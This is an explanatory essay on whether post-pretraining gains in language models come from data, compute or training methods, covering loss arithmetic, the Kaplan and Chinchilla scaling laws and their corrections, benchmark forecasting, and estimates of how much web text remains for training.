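# Where AI capability gains come from after web-scale pretraining: data, compute or better training methods

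## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that predict text. For several years the companies that develop these models, called labs, improved them mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text from the internet, with more computing power ("compute"). By the mid-2020s the leading labs were already training on much of the usable public web, so they could no longer add web text on the same scale, but the models kept improving. People who study AI disagree about why. Some credit better training methods and more compute, while others think data still accounts for most of the improvement. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what to call things, so the terms need some care.

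### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. A developer starts with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. There may be hundreds of billions of them. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training loop. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. The training program compares those probabilities with the real text and computes a penalty, called the loss. It then adjusts the parameters to make the real text slightly more probable and moves on to the next stretch. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), regards most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

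A freshly pretrained model continues text. If asked a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, makes the model usable. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. If a model writes sixteen solutions to an algebra problem and three reach the right answer, the adjustment makes the steps in those three more likely next time. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

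In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that gives the model tools and files) lets the model apply it. The stages are less clearly divided in practice. Many labs add a "mid-training" phase, in which the model still predicts text but the developer has chosen the text to build particular skills.

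After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, but each answer still takes compute to produce. The model can reply at once or first write out a long chain of reasoning. It can also produce many independent solutions, from which the user or a program picks one. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* call using extra compute on each answer inference-time scaling. A lab pays for training once and for inference compute every time somebody uses the model.

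### Tokens, loss and FLOP

Models process text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. In the example sentence "The kettle is boiling.", each word and the full stop will count as one token. A model is given "The" and has to predict the rest. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Text so far | True next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
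|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The kettle | is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The kettle is | boiling | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle is boiling | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 9.90, an average of 2.48 over the four tokens. This average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raising *e* to the power 2.48 gives the perplexity, about 11.9, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among about twelve equally likely tokens. If further training doubles the probability of "boiling" to 0.40, the loss falls to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10.

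Greene does the same calculation with base-2 logarithms, which gives the number of bits needed to store each token for a reader who has the same model. Doubling the probability of "boiling" reduces that number by one. This is why researchers describe prediction and compression as the same thing.

More than half of the loss in the example comes from "kettle", and training will never remove much of it, because thousands of words can follow "The". Every body of text has a floor below which no model can reduce the loss, and the part above that floor is called the reducible loss. The average loss also depends on how the developer splits the text into tokens. If "is boiling" were a single token with probability 0.05, the model would predict the sentence equally well and the total loss would still be 9.90, but the average over three tokens would be 3.30. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity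 As Measure of Intelligence*, names this dependence on tokenization as one of the two obvious problems with comparing loss between model families, the other being that loss covers only pretraining.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For a standard "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.67 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP. If the size of the model is fixed, doubling the text also doubles the compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of data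 and compute. Researchers try to separate them with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from N and D.

### Where a gain can come from

A lab that wants a better model has at least six things it can change.

| Possible source of gain | What the developer does | What people tend to call it |
|---|---|---|
| More text | Adds tokens the model has never seen, such as new web pages, books or code | Data, or simply "scale" |
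| Better text | Filters the text, changes the mix, or has a model write or rewrite some of it | Data quality, often filed under "algorithmic progress" |
| More pretraining compute | Trains a bigger model, or makes more passes over the same text | Compute, or "scale" |
| Better training algorithms | Changes the network's design or the rule that adjusts its parameters | "Algorithmic progress", "optimisation" |
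| Reinforcement learning | Trains the model on its own scored attempts at tasks | Post-training, also "optimisation" |
| More compute at the time of use | Lets the model reason for longer or try more often | Inference scaling |

"Optimisation" has two largely unrelated meanings here. In pretraining, an optimiser is the rule that uses the loss to adjust the model's parameters. A recent example is Muon, which some developers have adopted in place of the older AdamW. A better optimiser lets a model learn more from the same text with the same compute. In reinforcement learning, optimising a model means training it to earn a higher reward, which requires a supply of tasks and a reliable way to score them. The claim that "gains now come from optimisation" could therefore refer to a better update rule or to reinforcement learning, such as training a model on programming tasks for weeks.

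The term "algorithmic progress" is more confusing. Forecasters commonly split AI progress into growth in compute and everything else, and call everything else algorithmic. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects that this second category includes a great deal of work on data, and would split progress into compute, algorithms and data. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, who has himself published estimates of "algorithmic progress", now calls the phrase "probably a bit of a misnomer" and prefers "software progress", which he defines as better algorithms and better data together. A figure for algorithmic progress therefore doesn't prove that anyone improved an algorithm. Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten, is the hardest to classify because it is training data, but labs get more of it through better methods and the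 compute to run them.

The last two rows of the table are hard to tell apart because of their timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three distinct changes that arrived within the same few months: heavier use of RL, models that write out their reasoning, and more inference compute. A chart of scores over time cannot separate their effects.

### Measuring a better recipe

To compare a better method with a larger training run, researchers measure the gains from both in compute. Suppose that labs needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance last year, and that a new recipe reaches it with 10^24. The compute-efficiency gain is 4. If a lab now uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the new recipe, its "effective compute" is four times that, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is how much the old recipe would have needed to produce an equally good model.

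This arithmetic assumes that a gain of 4 at one compute budget is still 4 at a larger one. Some improvements help big models more than small ones, so a single number can't describe their gain. The gain also depends on the test used to measure it. A recipe that cuts compute by a factor of 4 on a test of general knowledge might save much less on programming. It also matters which compute is counted. Ho points out that when a developer trains a small model on text from a large one, the usual practice is to count only the small model's training. This makes the gain look larger than the real saving.

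We also can't tell from the number what caused the gain. If the new recipe combines cleaner text with a better optimiser, the factor of 4 is their combined effect, and measuring how much each contributed takes further experiments.

### The two answers

One answer is that the web is nearly used up and the gains now come from methods and compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), written for people drafting AI laws, gave an early version of this answer. It reported growing evidence that progress through ever larger pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and that major companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use instead. On this view, the old pattern of pretraining needs more text as compute grows, but the public web is finite and a lab can filter it only so far. Capabilities have kept rising, so the gains must have other sources, and the obvious candidates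 are RL, longer reasoning, better training algorithms and more spending on chips.

The other answer is that gains still come mostly from data, but in new forms. Its defenders can accept that the supply of web pages is limited because they think other kinds of data now matter more. Millidge says labs have moved from almost uncurated web pages to specialised text, much of it synthetic, that targets the tasks they want a model to perform. His main example compares two openly released models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He describes their architecture and training set-up as practically identical and attributes Qwen3's much better results almost entirely to its training data. For reinforcement learning, labs pay doctors and PhDs to write questions with worked answers, and they commission close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on. Millidge counts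 all of this as data too.

He admits that his case is weak because he argues from experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison is weak evidence at best, since Qwen3's training set was larger as well as better targeted, so part of its advantage comes from quantity. He also concedes that getting RL to work took real algorithmic breakthroughs. And he compares today's models to a pupil coached hard for one exam, so some of the improvement may be in passing tests.

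The argument from the finite web has a gap too, because running out of web text doesn't mean running out of data, and Millidge describes many other sources. Some of these are hard to classify. A replica of Amazon's website, with a program that checks whether the model bought the right item, could count as data or as part of a training method, and whether someone concludes that data drives RL depends on which they choose. Once that is settled, there is still a question of cause and effect, which Millidge proposes testing at fixed compute. One would train a model with current methods on data from a few years ago, train another with the old methods on current data, and see how much of the improvement disappears in each case. He says he would bet that the datasets matter more.

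### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled training runs come closest to that test and give the field's best evidence of cause. A researcher changes one ingredient, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference. But these runs are small, and an ingredient may matter more or less in a much larger model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, pairs model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 in the example above. Such experiments also need a suitable measure. A model tends to have a low loss on text that resembles its training text, so the essay compares its models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of on loss.

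Estimates of the text supply cover only how much text exists and when training runs will have used it all. They are direct evidence on whether web text is running out, but they do not measure capability, so they cannot establish that progress would stop if it did.

Statistical studies look at models that labs have already built. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, assembles more than 200 models with their scores on standard texts and fits a formula to estimate how fast efficiency has improved. This approach can cover larger models than most experimenters can afford to train. But researchers often have to guess at compute figures that labs keep secret, and the effects of better data and better algorithms are hard to separate because both appear in the same models.

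Labs' own loss figures come from frontier models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of code from the company's codebase that it held out of training. Kaplan has published a curve for Anthropic. Figures like these can show whether pretraining is still improving, at least on the text measured, but not why. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, because without it a reader can't tell whether loss fell because of better training methods or more compute.

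Loss figures don't measure the effect of anything done after pretraining, so evidence for RL and longer reasoning has to come from other studies. The useful studies start from the same pretrained model and vary the amount of RL or the compute used for each answer. Capability trends reflect the whole process, from raw text to finished product, and researchers can compare them with labs' spending on compute. A trend can show that progress sped up in a certain year and rule out causes that came later, but it is poor evidence for choosing between causes that began at the same time.

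All of this evidence concerns the past, and many readers care more about what comes next. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* places such questions on a continuum, from those people ultimately care about, such as whether future gains will depend more on compute or on algorithms, to concrete ones that researchers can answer but that may matter less. One concrete question is how much a data filter saved in 2024. The answer applies to later models only if the filter still has bad text to remove.

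## Training runs with plenty of fresh text

In the simplest controlled experiments, researchers have more text than any model will read, so every token is new to the model. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss and fit a scaling law. Labs use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The laws also help identify where gains come from, because they estimate how much extra compute and extra text reduce loss when the training method stays the same.

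### Two laws that disagreed about size

The first scaling law that labs relied on for very large models came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, amount of text and compute, when the other factors weren't limiting it. In a power law, every doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Making the network deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, changed the loss by only a few percent.

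They advised spending most of any larger budget on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Labs built their models this way. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same amount.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between size and text in three ways:

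1. They trained each size of model on varying amounts of text and noted which model had the lowest loss at every level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. Models that were too small did badly, and so did models so large that the budget paid for little text. The losses therefore formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size.
3. They fitted one formula to all the runs.

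The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 by the first method, 0.49 by the second and 0.46 by the third, compared with 0.73 in the earlier law. So a lab with ten times the compute should roughly triple both the model's size and the amount of training text. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model a quarter the size of Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the industry's rule of thumb.

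Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the 2020 team to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. Developers normally reduce it over the course of a run. The 2020 team had used one long schedule for every run, so models stopped early missed the small final adjustments, and short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

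That explanation was mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues analysed more than 900 small training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They started from a close copy of the 2020 set-up and corrected one thing at a time. On a large collection of web text, the exponent for model size changed as follows.

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | Growth of the best model for ten times the compute |
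|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Also count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimiser's settings for each model size | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

(The 2020 team's raw exponent was 0.88. They got to their published 0.73 by adjusting for the number of tokens the model processed between adjustments.)

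During warm-up, the opening phase of training, the learning rate rises gradually. In the 2020 runs this phase lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. A tiny model would have done best with about that much text or less in total, so it had to be trained on extra text just to finish the warm-up. This made small models appear to need more text than they did. The need for text then seemed to grow slowly, so larger budgets appeared to call mainly for larger models. Matching the learning-rate decay, the 2022 team's own explanation, moved the exponent by only 0.03.

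Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the difference between the two laws mainly to how each team counted parameters. The 2020 team left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers the network can use and make up a much larger share of small models than of big ones. Counting them largely reconciles the two laws. This explanation overlaps with the last-layer correction in the table. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a review of the field, treats the older law as a fair approximation for small models that becomes inaccurate when labs extend it to large ones.

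### The formula and its correction

The third method used by Hoffmann and colleagues fits the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens to this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from learning from only D tokens in a limited number of training steps. These two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set how large they are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

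The published values of these five constants had a problem. They implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the same paper's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their best fit was quite different:

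- Original fit: L = 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285
- Refit: L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

With the refitted constants, the best ratio is around 20, which agrees with the other two methods. The original team confirmed that their program had averaged the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped searching before it found the best fit. The same fault produced error bars so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

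The refit allows a comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla. These are the formula's predictions, not measured losses.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little text. By the same formula, DeepMind could have matched Gopher with about half the compute by training a model of 47 billion parameters on some 890 billion tokens. This saving could be credited to either better methods or data. The architecture and the kind of text are the same, and the only discovery is how to divide the compute between parameters and tokens. Forecasters would count a twofold saving like this as algorithmic progress, even though the lab would achieve it by using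 three times as much text.

### What ten times the compute buys

The formula also gives the return to compute when a lab divides its budget as well as possible. Since C = 6ND, a lab with a fixed budget that makes its model 1% larger must use about 1% less text. The first reducible term then falls by α percent and the second rises by β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

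Because α and β are nearly equal, the two terms should be nearly equal too, as they are for Chinchilla. Putting D = C/(6N) into this equation and solving it shows that the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), and the best D as C to the power α/(α+β). Putting those back into A/N^α and B/D^β makes both terms shrink at the same rate, so

reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, αβ/(α+β) is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or about 0.178. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, which is 0.66, so it removes about a third. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. Starting from Gopher's budget, the refit gives these values:

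| Training compute | Best model size | Best amount of text | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 72 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion tokens | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.922 |
| 100 times as much | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

The first row almost exactly matches Chinchilla. Returns diminish as compute grows. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, and the second lowers it by 0.035 while using ten times as much compute. Both reductions are tiny relative to the total loss, under 3% for the first step. Whether they matter depends on how much they improve what a model can do.

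Each tenfold increase in compute also requires about three times as much text. If a lab has only 1.3 trillion tokens, it can still use ten times the compute to train a model ten times larger. The formula then predicts a reducible loss of 0.113, not much worse than the 0.104 it predicts with more text. So a shortage of text hurts only a little at first. But the text term stays at 0.077 however large the model gets, so a larger model can't remove nearly half of the original reducible loss, unless reading the same text again helps. The formula also becomes unreliable as text per parameter falls. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were far higher than the formula predicted, and those runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4.

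Labs often overtrain, using a smaller model and more text than the compute-optimal ratio recommends, because a smaller model takes less compute each time somebody uses it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. If a lab used the compute in the table's first row to train a model a quarter of the recommended size on four times the text, the refit predicts a reducible loss about 12% higher. A compute-optimal model could reach that loss with just over half the training compute, but the smaller model needs only about a quarter as much compute for each token it processes in use. This can easily be worth it for a model with millions of users, so labs want more text than the compute-optimal figures suggest.

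### Why the fits are fragile

The estimate that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss changes little under the original constants, which give an exponent of 0.155 instead of the refit's 0.178. On that fit, ten times the compute removes 30%. The compute needed to halve the reducible loss changes more, from 49 times to about 88 times. Both fits use runs from the same experiments. Even within the refit, moving α and β together by one standard error changes the compute needed for halving to anywhere between roughly 40 and 60 times.

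Weng uses the same episode to argue that small decisions in the fitting, such as rounding, can change the resulting law. The 2022 paper printed β as 0.28, while the more exact value was 0.2849, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this alone inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens. Weng also lists noise in the measured losses, the range of model sizes included and the definition of a parameter. Readers can change the precision or the range in her post's interactive simulation and see how the forecast changes. She doesn't think these problems overturn scaling laws, but she thinks people should stop treating them like laws of nature. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of published scaling laws, likewise trace conflicting conclusions to the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method.

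These errors grow because labs extrapolate so far. The largest of the nine fixed budgets in the 2022 study was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If two laws agree on the best model size at that budget, but one has an exponent of 0.73 and the other 0.50, the first predicts an optimal model 11 times larger than the second at 10^26 FLOP. Even the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale.

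Estimates can also be wrong because researchers assume the wrong shape for the curve. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* examines the second method, in which researchers fit a parabola to each valley. Even in simulations without noise, this gave systematically wrong estimates of the best model size whenever α and β differed, because the true valley isn't a parabola. The method got the exponents right but not the constant in front of them. The formula for L(N, D) may need changing too, since it treats size and text as separate penalties that add up. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a version in which the two interact, and the results show that a close fit to existing runs is weak evidence that a formula will predict new ones well. Both versions explained more than 99% of the variation in one large set of runs, but when the researchers extrapolated to larger models, the standard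 formula's error was about three times that of the alternative.

For the question of what drives gains, I would rank these problems in order of how much they matter.

The best split between model size and amount of training text is the least certain result, followed by the compute needed to halve the loss. The finding that returns diminish smoothly is by far the most certain, because all of these fits show it.

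### From loss to benchmark scores

Users care about what a model can do, and loss is only an indirect measure of that. Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score in two stages. They first use compute to predict the loss, or the probability a model gives to the right answers, and then fit a second curve from that quantity to the score. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models.

A team at Apple tried to skip the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. Their main training mix was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, from easy science questions to programming, and found that one simple formula described most of the results:

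−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and A and α differ between benchmarks. The formula has no floor like E because the team assumes that a model with unlimited compute could get everything right.

They chose the formula because it fitted the data, but a simple case suggests why it might fit. If a question has one correct answer and the model must produce it exactly, the chance of success, Q, is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. The total loss on the answer is −log Q, so if that loss falls as a power law, −log Q does too. In this invented example, the answer is ten tokens long and the loss on it halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

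| Compute | Loss per token of the answer | Probability of each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.115 | 0.89 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.94 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 0.97 | 75% |

The loss improves steadily from the first row, but on a test of 200 such questions the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about two right. The score then climbs quickly and later levels off. Krajewski and colleagues saw this S-shape in several of their benchmarks.

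The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula with a bend was slightly less accurate on average, though it was more accurate on half of the benchmarks. The direct method also extrapolated better than the two-stage one, in which errors from the first stage carry over into the second. This is good evidence that scores can be predicted for small increases in compute, but labs have to plan for increases much larger than a factor of 6.7.

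Researchers have argued for years over whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and Krajewski and colleagues describe both positions. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps can be artefacts of scoring. The table above shows how a test that gives no credit for nine correct tokens out of ten can make steady progress look like a jump. On this view, researchers could predict the improvement by measuring the probability of the right answer. Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks jumps once the loss falls below a certain level, and they regard the jump as real.

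If scoring causes the jump, applying a better measure to small models will give warning of it, but if there is a true threshold, small models that haven't reached it may show nothing useful. The Apple results fit the scoring explanation better where they apply, but they can't settle the matter because the team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, which leaves out the range where a sudden ability would first appear. Both explanations could also be right, for different tasks. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, yet on some individual problems performance got worse as models grew before it improved.

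### One recipe and one kind of text

Each of these laws describes one training method applied to one body of text. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their law depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Their models did worse on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, than on the kind they were trained on, but improved on both at about the same rate. But the quality of the training text can change the best use of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which found that a lab with better text should use fewer tokens per parameter.

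The common view is that a change of method usually moves the whole scaling curve down without changing its slope. Weng cites 2017 experiments on translation, speech, images and text in which the task determined the exponent and the choice of architecture mostly shifted the curve. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* draws the pessimistic conclusion that even if a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, each further gain in quality still requires exponentially more compute, though from a lower starting point.

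The runs by Porian and colleagues are a partial exception. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser cut the loss a lot for their small models but hardly at all for their larger ones, while the benefit of learning-rate decay persisted as the runs grew.

Theory offers little help in predicting which improvements will keep their value in large runs. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a power law exactly, but for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. They suggest that power laws may come from language itself, in which a few words are very common and many are rare. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* cites evidence that researchers can't easily predict a break in a trend from smaller runs. For now, a lab that keeps the same training recipe and kind of text can expect each tenfold increase in compute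 to remove about a third of the remaining reducible loss, as long as it can also find three times as much fresh text.

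## Estimates of how much text exists and how fast it is used

Labs have so far found most of their new text on the web. The usual estimate of how much there is comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the effective stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected models to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

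### From web pages to tokens

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index must hold about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

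The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues treated each of these numbers as a range and simulated many combinations. This gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

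They then adjusted the total for quality and repetition. From other researchers' filtering experiments, they judged that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. Because a model also learns something from reading the same text again, they multiplied what was left by a factor of up to five. Roughly, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens leaves 102 trillion, and counting each of those three times gives 306 trillion. The well-known figure of 300 trillion therefore includes repetition, and on these assumptions the indexed web has only about 100 trillion different tokens worth training on.

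As a check, the team also estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users instead of from web pages. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and added uploads from earlier years in proportion to the number of users. The total of 3,100 trillion tokens includes text that search engines can't reach, so it serves as an upper limit for the indexed web.

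### The forecast of when models will use it

The largest training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010, and by 2024 they held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues extended that trend. They made a second projection from the compute labs could afford, assuming 20 tokens per parameter, and weighted the two equally. The median date at which a training run would use the full stock of text was 2028, and that run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

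The range of dates is narrow because demand grows so fast, even though the size of the stock is very uncertain. When demand multiplies by 2.4 each year, a stock ten times larger lasts only 2.6 years longer. New pages add little, since the team estimated that the indexed web grows by between zero and 10% a year.

Overtraining has a larger effect on when the text runs out. The team expected the stock to last until 2027 if labs used five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times as many.

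### Why the first forecast was too early

Epoch AI's earlier forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), was more pessimistic. It predicted that labs would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in early and mid-2024 from its two projections, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

An earlier estimate put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Two findings from 2023 raised that to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion. Carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Models can also be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

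The 2022 forecast was right about demand. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, so labs passed 10 trillion almost exactly on schedule. They could do so because the supply of good text was much larger than the team had thought. The 2024 estimate could also change, because better filtering would alter how much text counts as usable.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Developers of models with downloadable weights often publish how much text they used. The figures below for Llama, Qwen and GLM models come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of these disclosures up to February 2026. Those for Microsoft's model come from *TAI #208*, in the Towards AI newsletter. The rest come from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

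Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The table counts those "active" parameters, since they determine the training compute.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 17 billion | 2,350 |
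| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 480 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 40 billion | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 20 trillion | 55 billion | 360 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 33.6 trillion | 35 billion | 960 |

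Starting from Llama 3, growth of 2.4 times a year gives 36 trillion tokens by April 2025, about what Meta and Alibaba used. It gives about 100 trillion by June 2026, far more than the models in the table used. Their training sets stopped growing in 2025, at roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate. If training sets started growing at the old rate again from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they would reach 300 trillion at the end of 2028.

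These models have also used less human text than the totals suggest. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and the largest part, about 9 trillion, is a mix of filtered web pages and synthetic text based on them. Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its developers had over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that these included other media as well as text.

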